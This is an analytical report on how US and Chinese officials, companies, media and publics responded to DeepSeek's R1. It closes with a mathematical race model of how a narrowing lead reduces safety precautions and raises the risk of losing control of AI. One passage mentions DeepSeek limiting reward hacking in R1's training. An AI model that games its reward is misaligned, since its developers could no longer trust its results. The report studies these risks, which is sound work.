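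The bans on government devices were narrower and easier to agree on. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state-owned devices at the end of January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood introduced a bill to do the same for federal devices. These measures addressed data security and had little bearing on copies of R1 running on American servers, which don't have to send any data to China.

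People also disagreed about how R1 would affect spending on data centres. Investors had feared that it would reduce spending on chips, but most people in Washington expected spending to increase. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thought R1 would push the government to invest more in research and infrastructure. Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford, predicted that technology billionaires would convince Trump that the contest was "existential". Trager was less certain that the money would be well spent. He told Meyer that staying at the frontier may not be worth ten times the investment if a fast follower can capture most of the gains, but that nobody yet knew.

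### OpenAI's letter to the White House

OpenAI had a direct interest in the matter, since DeepSeek's free app had displaced its own at the top of Apple's ranking. On 13 March 2025 it sent the White House fifteen pages of proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) played down R1's abilities, calling them "at best on par with several US models". It used the release instead as a measure of the competition, and concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The letter asked for action in five areas:

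- Regulation. Companies would work with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. They would also be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, a safety-testing bill that the state's governor had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that this needed an act of Congress.
- Export controls. The government would keep advanced chips from China and might restrict more types, but would remove the caps on how many chips friendly countries can buy.
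- Copyright. Courts and officials would continue to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, which requires no permission from the owners.
- Infrastructure. Data centres would get tax credits, loans, faster permits and priority for gas turbines.
- Government use. Agencies would buy AI tools faster and pay for custom models for national security.

OpenAI named DeepSeek in only one of these five proposals, the one on copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument fits R1 badly, because R1's advance over V3 did not come from more books and newspapers.

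OpenAI also called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It gave no evidence of a subsidy. It based the claim of state control on Chinese law, which requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and on the possibility that the Party could force the company to tamper with its models. Those are good reasons for a power company not to build on DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that the Chinese state was running the company, which Liang's hedge fund had funded.

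Anthropic's response to the same request raised a different danger. According to The Decoder, it focused on how readily R1 gave out information about biological weapons. That is a worry about misuse, so neither company's main point about R1 was that people might lose control of such a system.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI's letter influenced the government. The letter was one of more than 10,000 comments on the plan that the White House (2025) published in April. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 shared several of OpenAI's aims, including faster construction and fewer state rules, but in January Trump had already ordered the removal of "barriers" to American AI leadership.

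### What the House committee alleged

The most hostile official account of DeepSeek came from the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In its summary of its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025, the committee called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four allegations, some more firmly than others.

| Allegation | How firmly the committee put it | What bears on it |
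|---|---|---|
| The app sends Americans' data to China through systems linked to a company that Washington lists as a Chinese military company | As fact | DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law on data |
| DeepSeek slants its answers to suit the Party, as Chinese law requires | As fact | Users can check this by asking about Tiananmen Square |
| DeepSeek built its model by unlawfully distilling American ones | "highly likely" | DeepSeek admits that V3's web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but denies including them deliberately |
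| DeepSeek relies on advanced Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that now need an export licence | "appears", "reportedly" | Chinese firms could legally buy H800s until October 2023 |

The allegation that DeepSeek has chips that are "now" restricted does not prove smuggling, because a chip that needed a licence in April 2025 may have been legal when DeepSeek bought it. The summary opens with an unnamed American AI executive who put the country's lead at "closer to three months" than eighteen. Fist's estimate of about eight months, from the week before, was at least attributed and explained.

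The committee soon dropped some of its hedges. The chairman's press release of the same day, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states the allegation about unlawfully obtained training material as fact. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) is nearly identical but keeps a "likely" in that allegation. By 25 April, in House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Select* (2025), the committee was telling readers that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other vendors. That may be true, but the summary had qualified the claim with "appears" and "reportedly".

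The committee recommended wider and better-enforced export controls, and asked the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI". *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reported that the committee also announced an investigation into Nvidia. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the Commerce Department was placing new limits on Nvidia's exports, the first under Trump, at about the same time, but did not suggest that the committee's work had caused them.

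The four allegations are about spying, censorship, theft and smuggling, and none is about loss of control. The recommendation on "strategic surprise" is vague enough to cover loss of control, but the phrase usually refers to something a rival does.

### What R1 started and what it strengthened

Several of the decisions and slogans that people later associated with DeepSeek came before the reaction of 27 January, as the order of events that month shows:

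- 15 January 2025. In his farewell address, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. He also warned of new threats if there were no safeguards, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).
- 18 January. Axios, an American news site, described what Biden's senior officials had told its reporters in private. "Every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us", it wrote, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces.
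- 20 January. Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, as the Republican platform had promised the summer before. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day.
- 21 January. Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, took out a full page in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan.
- 23 January. Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI.

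R1 therefore cannot have caused the revocation, and Wang's advertisement could have been a response to R1 only if it was produced very quickly. In February, an executive at the defence software company Palantir repeated the substance of Wang's advertisement when he told investors that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quoted him and complained that the conversation had moved from responsible oversight to "justifying abandoning safeguards". The events of the week of 20 January suggest that this shift was already well under way.

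The story of an AI race with China also predated DeepSeek's January 2025 releases. Transformer traces it to 2017 and notes that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI and found that competition was the most common, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That year a congressional commission also recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

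R1 made the story of an AI race with China more concrete. Until then, Americans who warned about Chinese AI had to point mainly to plans, budgets and research papers. Now they could point to a product that anyone could install on a phone and that had apparently cut one company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day. Congress also had a company to investigate and an app to ban, so DeepSeek's success led directly to the device bans and the Select Committee's report, but not to the deregulation.

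The argument about open models changed most. Before R1, the usual objection to releasing American models openly was that China would copy them. Rampell pointed out that American companies were now trying to copy a Chinese one. Keeping American models closed would not stop China from having good models, and it would leave developers around the world to build on Chinese ones. Supporters of openness had made similar arguments before, but had no example nearly as good.

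Otherwise, R1 mostly strengthened demands whose direction was already settled. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Cruz said that America had "to beat China in the AI race" and his Democratic colleague Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Both would very likely have said so without R1. How much R1 strengthened such demands is uncertain, because CSET's count stops in 2020 and nobody seems to have made a comparable one for the months before and after the release.

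### Who built the race story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that American technology companies largely constructed the story of a race with China and have profited from it. One of his co-authors made their case in Transformer, writing that the companies raised China whenever they wanted something from government. Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese military AI while seeking Pentagon contracts, and Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. Andreessen's firm paid for the website that opposed SB 1047. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

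Other researchers describe a similar pattern. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that since the mid-2010s companies and their allies have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses first linked unrestricted AI development to American values and senators then did the same. Chris Coons, a Democrat, suggested that AI built on those values could guard against the spread of the "Chinese system".

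This is good evidence that companies used the story, but weaker evidence that they created it. Coons may have held his view before any executive testified. Transformer itself reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI project like the Manhattan Project, and that one official was unpersuaded, concluding "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* puts more of the responsibility on state actors and policy commentators, who came to treat AI as a national security issue because it has military as well as civilian uses.

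The companies have also disagreed about what winning the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, as Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Since companies use the story of a race to argue for opposing policies, it looks more like a common way of framing their arguments than only a lobbying device.

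People worried about catastrophic risks from AI helped to write that vocabulary too. Transformer names several officials and researchers behind the export controls of 2022, among them Jason Matheny, who had earlier worked on existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, the idea spread among Biden's advisers that AGI might come soon and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how an early interest in preventing the misuse of advanced AI by anyone turned, around 2021 and 2022, into an interest in stopping China in particular. Race framing and concern about dangerous AI therefore grew up partly in the same offices, and a person could hold both. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the RAND think tank, which shaped the policy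 it criticises.)

One objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese competition is real and that many who warn about it are sincere. Transformer concedes that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The historian Niall Ferguson takes the contest for granted in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), where he sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. R1 is the obvious evidence for this objection, since a company that trails by several months and gives its work away is a serious competitor by any ordinary standard.

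Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing each other to AGI while Beijing pursues long-term economic development, though he does not deny that there is competition. R1 fits this view less neatly because Liang had said in 2023 that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI. But Liang's ambition does not refute the view, since it is evidence about one company, while Schumer's fear of China winning the race to AGI was about a country. Connecting the two would require knowing what the Chinese leadership wanted from DeepSeek, which few of the Americans quoted here tried to find out.

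## How did Chinese leaders, state media and the public respond?

Chinese leaders honoured DeepSeek's founder, and state bodies hurried to install the company's models. Within months, officials were vetting investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers. State media presented R1 as proof that American chip controls had failed. Much of the public was proud too, though some engineers pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on American software.

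### Two invitations for Liang Wenfeng

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's draft work report for the year. Li's office must therefore have invited Liang because of V3 and the company's earlier models. Chinese leaders had evidently noticed DeepSeek before most American investors, since American technology shares did not fall until a week after the symposium.

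Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attended Xi Jinping's symposium for private business. Regulators had stopped the stock market listing of Ma's payments company, Ant Group, at the last minute in 2020, so his presence suggested that Xi wanted to reassure private companies in general. The Carnegie Endowment sees such invitations as a sign of new confidence among leaders who seem to have been surprised by their own developers' success. The invitations strongly suggest that the leadership valued DeepSeek, but they reveal little about what leaders thought about AI risk.

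Xi's priorities were clearer in April, when the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, he called for a nationwide effort to achieve self-reliance in AI, with hardware and software that were "independent and controllable" (自主可控). "Controllable" here refers to a supply of technology that no foreign government can cut off, rather than to human control of AI systems.

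### The rush to install DeepSeek

Beijing's AI+ initiative already aimed to spread AI applications through industry, public services and government. The Carnegie Endowment calls it a "policy meme" because it assigned no tasks to particular ministries and worked mainly as a slogan that local officials could act on. R1 gave those officials a strong model they could install for free. Doctors used DeepSeek to help with treatment plans, hotel groups used it for customer service, and officials used it in searches for missing people. The north-eastern province of Liaoning set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

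State-owned companies and local governments, many of them heavily in debt, led the rush into AI projects. Private investors were more cautious. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Provincial leaders had political reasons to go ahead anyway, since AI projects attract investment and make an administration look competent. They had done much the same after the national AI plan of 2017. These political motives make it hard to tell how many of the new projects met a real need.

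The installations brought AI to people who had never used it. Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technical breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era") that DeepSeek had given the whole population an "AI enlightenment" on an unprecedented scale. Wang's examples of where people now encountered it included web portals, cloud platforms and government systems.

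### A tighter hold on the company

Officials also became protective of DeepSeek. In Zhejiang, its home province, the authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Officials told leading AI researchers elsewhere in China to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they revealed sensitive information.

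The Carnegie Endowment's theory that Beijing tightens control over AI when it feels strong, and loosens it when it feels behind, may explain this mixture of praise and restriction. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, who developed the theory, think that the economy matters too, because strict rules are easier to afford when growth is high. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

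| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States, perhaps ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, a national AI law delayed |
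| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after R1 | Weak, with little private investment in AI | Undecided |

The last row is a hard case for the theory because strong AI should lead Beijing to tighten control, while a weak economy should lead it to loosen control. Singer and Sheehan write that the two factors had not moved in opposite directions since 2017, but their own account of the years before 2020 does not fit this well. Growth was healthy then, leaders thought Chinese AI was still catching up, and policy was loose. If that case is a guide, leaders' confidence in the technology matters more than the economy, and control should have tightened after R1. But it is only one case, and Singer and Sheehan make no firm prediction.

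The early signs of tightening could have other explanations. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content, which Singer and Sheehan count as evidence of growing control. But the regulators had published a draft the previous September, when, according to the same theory, China was still loosening control. The passport measures and the instructions to headhunters look like protection against foreign poaching and spying, and a government might want that protection however confident it felt.

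There was also less need to tighten control over what chatbots say. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the internet regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials had become more relaxed about chatbots. A chatbot's answer about Tiananmen reaches only one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

Closer official attention could still affect safety. Chinese developers had been fairly free to set their own policies on the risks of frontier models, but a company the Party watches closely may hesitate to depart from what it thinks the Party wants. That might make it more or less careful, depending on the leadership's priorities.

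In the summer of 2026, Beijing still had not chosen between development and security. Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models, although some observers had expected the government to stop them. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July that countries should encourage open source, and some listeners thought this settled the matter. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that the next of Xi's four points was about being aware of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by Xi that development and security depend on each other, and adds that China's rules on generative AI repeat it.

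China's planning ministry tied the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and its standards body started drafting rules on how developers release and reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Eighteen months after R1, this is some tightening, but it is much milder than the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, in which regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. On balance, a weak form of the theory holds, because confidence did bring more control, but slowly, and at first mostly over DeepSeek's people and contacts.

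### The language of pride

In February 2025 Xinhua, the state news agency, described R1 with the phrase *héng kōng chū shì* (横空出世), which Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, translate as an "arrival out of nowhere". Educated Chinese readers know the phrase as the opening of a poem by Mao Zedong about the Kunlun mountains. The article placed China in the lead, with the United States following. R1's test scores did not support that claim, since they roughly matched those of a model OpenAI had previewed four months before R1's release.

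Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, had already made an even grander claim. In a late January post on the social network Weibo, he called DeepSeek perhaps a breakthrough on the scale of the "nation's destiny" (国运, *guóyùn*), a term Chinese writers use for the rise and fall of a country's fortunes over generations.

Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of Guangdong, praised DeepSeek for shaking the American giants "with the courage and vigor of one who fears not the tiger", in a translation by MEMRI, an American institute that monitors foreign media. The phrase comes from a Chinese saying about a newborn calf. Huang then used DeepSeek's example in telling his own province to leave low-value industries behind and take the lead in new ones. Guangdong had long been the country's technology centre, and DeepSeek came from Zhejiang, so the speech was also about competition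 among provinces.

Two fund managers quoted by ThePrint, an Indian news site, spoke in similar terms. One said DeepSeek had relieved worries at home and caused panic among big American companies, and the other thought it made China a global leader in AI. Both managed funds that stood to gain if technology shares rose. State promotion may have added to the online discussion. Graphika, which analyses influence campaigns, told Reuters that the online activity around DeepSeek reflected China's interest in the AI race.

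The editorial board of the *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal that many Chinese intellectuals read, called DeepSeek's rise a "historic event" (Lu's translation, in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*). The board argued that R1 had disproved the idea that progress belongs to whoever has the most capital. It also thought that open models had made AI cheap enough for schools, hospitals and factories, and that American companies would have to rethink their reliance on patents and money.

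The board's complaint about Silicon Valley resembles that of Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues. The board accused American technology investors, naming Peter Thiel, of playing up the rivalry with China to obtain export controls and domestic deregulation. It also objected to OpenAI's March 2025 letter, which contrasted "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI, but drew an equally simple contrast between "runaway tech capital" and AI that suits society. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose newsletter published the translation, called some of the board's comparisons "overly crude".

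Unlike most of the celebrations, the editorial also included warnings about AI. The board feared that automation would damage work, ethics and social ties, and that people would lose touch with the real world. It blamed the profit motive and trusted "collective action under socialism" to prevent the harm. These fears are about what AI's owners do to society, and on that view the remedy is a different owner. They have little in common with the fear that an AI system might escape any owner's control.

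### Engineers, users and worried workers

Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered for DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. China could eventually make its own chips, but developers would also have to rewrite years of code tuned for Nvidia's.

State media described the same problem once they had a solution to announce. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* acknowledged in late 2026 that developers had built around CUDA for years, and that adapting to Huawei's Ascend chips had been slow and costly. DeepSeek had just published the software it used to run one of its models on those chips for paying customers. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and the release does not show that DeepSeek could train its next model without Nvidia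 chips.

Some people in the industry did not think of their work as a national contest. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted one of them in an interview with a Rest of World journalist, who had used the person as a source for a story on why Chinese AI specialists stay in China. The source said that Americans think China wants to unseat them, when "young people were inspired by new technology developments such as OpenAI". In 2023, Liang likewise described his own motives as having more to do with the difficulty of AGI than with the United States.

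In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, against fewer than 45 percent of Americans. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, warns against taking such answers at face value. State companies laid off more than 24 million people by the end of 1999, and Qian argues that this taught Chinese workers to treat disruption as inevitable and adapt without complaint. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because someone who rushes to learn AI for fear of losing a job looks much like an enthusiast in a survey.

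Social media posts may be more revealing. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, the month R1 was released. Official and corporate accounts mostly wrote about compliance with the rules, while ordinary users were satirical, angry or anxious about misinformation, plagiarism and authorship. Zhang reports that posts raising existential concerns or questions of justice got up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy.

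The 7.3-fold difference may come partly from who was posting. Verified individuals with large followings averaged about 118 likes a post and verified organisations about 16, also a ratio of 7.3. The sample also ends too early to show how R1 affected opinion.

By October 2026 DeepSeek had become part of youth culture in ways that had little to do with geopolitics. TMTPost's *当DeepSeek成为一种亚文化* ("When DeepSeek becomes a subculture") describes how fans turned the whale in the company's logo into a "whale girl" in a maid's uniform. Fans joke that she eats for free, meaning that the model uses a lot of computing power and does little work.

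### Liu and Widder's comparison of four groups

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder made the most direct comparison of how Americans and Chinese talked about R1. They collected US government documents, articles from Xinhua's website Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, all from the months after the release, so that they could compare official with public opinion in each country as well as one country with the other. They then identified how each group mainly talked about DeepSeek under three themes, sovereignty, scale and openness. Each theme connects something physical (a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights) to a political story.

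The chips gave the clearest contrast. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800, and each group saw something different in it:

| Body of text | What the chip meant | How the argument went |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks | The House Select Committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the controls, and asked whether restricted chips reached China through Singapore |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed | DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI |
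| Reddit | Nvidia's share price | Efficient models might reduce demand for chips |
| Zhihu | A continuing dependence | DeepSeek was an achievement but still needed CUDA |

Both governments could fit almost any result into their arguments. American controls led Nvidia to make the weaker H800, a Chinese company did well with it, and the committee concluded that the controls should be stricter. Xinhuanet argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate on their own, and on that view a successful model proved the sanctions useless. If DeepSeek had failed, American officials could have said that the controls were working, and Chinese officials could have said that their country needed to become self-reliant faster.

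Liu and Widder find a similar loop in arguments about scale. Before R1, investors, electricity planners and the officials behind the export controls assumed that better AI requires ever more computing power. That belief led to spending on data centres, which people then cited as evidence for it. R1 came close to the best models with far less computing power than Americans had thought necessary, yet neither government gave up on scale. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more important to produce energy and build data centres quickly.

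Xinhuanet wrote that Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from the open-source community to contributing to it, and had broken through a "technology blockade". The Chinese state controls information closely, yet it celebrates software that anyone can alter. Grace X. Yang, who has analysed China's policy on open-source AI, explains that openness helps the country rely less on foreign technology, while the government keeps control of applications and data and steers innovation towards its own priorities.

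Liu and Widder use the term "discursive-material articulation" for a process in which claims about a race lead governments to approve spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that there is a race. They conclude that the commentary does more than describe the race. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people used the same hardware to argue for different things. It does not show that the competition is imaginary, and the gap in capability between the two countries' models can be measured however people describe it.

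The study also cannot show what elites believed. Official texts contain what a government chose to publish, and an official who privately feared loss of control could have approved the same Xinhuanet article as one who had never thought about it. The two sets of official texts also differ in kind, because American politicians argue with each other in public while Xinhua follows a single line. Most Reddit and Zhihu users are not elites, and Zhihu's moderators remove what the censors would not allow. Liu and Widder did not compare the texts with earlier ones, so they cannot say whether R1 changed how anyone talked. Loss of control is not among their three themes, but that means little because they chose the themes to suit arguments about a race.

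### The official story in 2026

State media returned to the "DeepSeek moment" in the summer of 2026, when new Chinese models were again in the news. In June the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the *People's Daily*, compared the phrase to "Sputnik moment", saying it "borrows from that same logic". GLM-5.2 prompted the article, which said the model cost about a sixth as much as comparable American ones. The newspaper called R1 "a preview" and claimed that nothing could stop more such moments. It cited a rise in the share of AI chips that China makes for itself, from about 10 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2026.

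A few weeks later, on 13 July, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the comparison and blamed it on Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality", although the site's sister paper had just made the same comparison. The article argued that Sputnik came out of a military standoff in which each bloc kept its technology to itself, whereas DeepSeek's work was civilian and open. It traced DeepSeek's approach to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit. In this view, advanced technology exists to provide public goods for everyone, not to outcompete rival powers.

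Part of the article's argument is fair, and Tim Fist had drawn the same contrast with Sputnik before Congress. The cultural explanation is much weaker. DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity about AGI, and the statements by Xi that the article quotes date from 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed. The article's opening list of Chinese breakthroughs also includes hypersonic systems, which are known mainly for their military uses.

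The article's timing suggests a diplomatic purpose. Three days after it appeared, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China will host in Shanghai. If Beijing wants other countries to build on Chinese models, it has good reason to describe them as a gift. Some countries already build on them. Rakuten's AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, had some government funding and turned out to be based on DeepSeek's V3. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the spread of Chinese models also gives Beijing leverage.

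After Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, the Global Times editorial *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (People's Daily Online, 2026) took up the generous tone, saying that China's technological catch-up belonged "not only to China, but also to the world". The competitive tone soon returned when DeepSeek published its software for Huawei's chips. Global Times' *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei* said that foreign predictions of a collapse of Chinese AI had themselves collapsed. Both pieces were in English, so the difference in tone cannot simply reflect whether state media were addressing foreign or Chinese readers.

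Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on his personal blog in September 2026 that AI would probably soon match him at his speciality, the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips. He said he kept going because other companies would end his career anyway if he slowed down, so he had to join "the cruel arms race, too". He agreed with the *People's Daily* that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI, but his reason was distrust of American companies. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

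The post went viral. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, most comments on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, another social network, supported him, and some readers dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings about major AI risks as alarmism. DeepSeek did not endorse the post or ask him to take it down.

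## Why might a rival's breakthrough change how much leaders worry about control?

Because R1 was a Chinese success, it could have changed how American and Chinese leaders viewed the risk of losing control of AI in different ways. American leaders might have felt that a smaller lead left them less room for caution, or begun to use "risk" mainly to mean what China might do. Chinese leaders might have become bolder, or more willing to regulate. They also now had domestic companies whose models might one day be hard to control. Each of these possibilities should leave different evidence.

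| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller lead leaves less room for caution | Officials or developers weaken safeguards after R1 and cite the narrower lead, while still calling the danger real | Safeguards weaken just as fast when the lead is growing |
| A foreign threat displaces other meanings of "risk" | People who used to raise loss of control talk about Chinese spying, censorship and theft instead | The same people raise both, or never raised loss of control |
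| Confidence makes a country bolder | Beijing drops or delays duties on developers of the strongest models | Beijing adds such duties |
| Confidence makes a country readier to regulate | Beijing adds duties that it held back while it felt behind | The new duties were already in draft before R1 |
| A capable home industry makes loss of control a domestic problem | Chinese officials and companies test Chinese models for it | Concern appears only in statements for foreigners, or only about American models |

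Leaders may also cut safety work because a rival is close, even if they are as worried about control as before.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe that situation mathematically. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. It has five parts:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
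- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

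Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to compete when

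*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for this case.

| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
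| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

At enmity 1, a lead that falls from 0.6 to 0.2 doubles the risk. Lower enmity reduces the risk at any given lead, but the lead still matters. At enmity 0.5, the same fall raises the risk from zero to 60 percent. In the last row, the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 0.2 chance of success. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the follower (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by competing.

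In this model, both teams know the chance of disaster exactly, and the leader accepts a higher chance because the follower is close, not because it is less afraid. The model therefore predicts that a breakthrough like R1 would reduce precautions, but it doesn't cover how worry would change.

In the model, risk also rises as teams know more about capabilities, which surprised its creators. With two teams, enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give zero risk if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. DeepSeek revealed a good deal about its capability to American competitors when it published R1's weights and training method. But it also shared technology and discoveries, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend because sharing can build trust and so lower enmity.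 It is unclear from the model which effect is larger.

### Where the model may not fit

In the model, both sides believe in the danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power and assume that its operators could keep the system under control. A follower who believed this would see no reason for precautions and would choose a safety level of 0 whatever the leader did. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep its safety no higher than its lead. At enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, its safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their assumptions imply that a concern gap can itself make a race more dangerous.

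The second assumption is that safety measures slow development. Gilad Abiri disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He writes that companies report faster development under well-designed governance, and he compares AI rules with the environmental standards that pushed carmakers towards electric cars. DeepSeek's limit on reward hacking is a small example in his favour, since it protected R1's programming results. A narrower lead is no reason to drop a precaution that doesn't slow development. But some precautions do, such as holding back a finished model for months of testing, and those are the ones at risk in a close race.

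States are also not single players, since American companies were already racing each other. In the model, when every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams affects how careful the leader is about safety. If the teams are companies, the leader's closest rival was probably another American company both before and after R1, so R1 should have changed little. R1 would matter more if an American company minded losing to DeepSeek much more than losing to an American competitor, but in the model, enmity is the same between every pair of teams.

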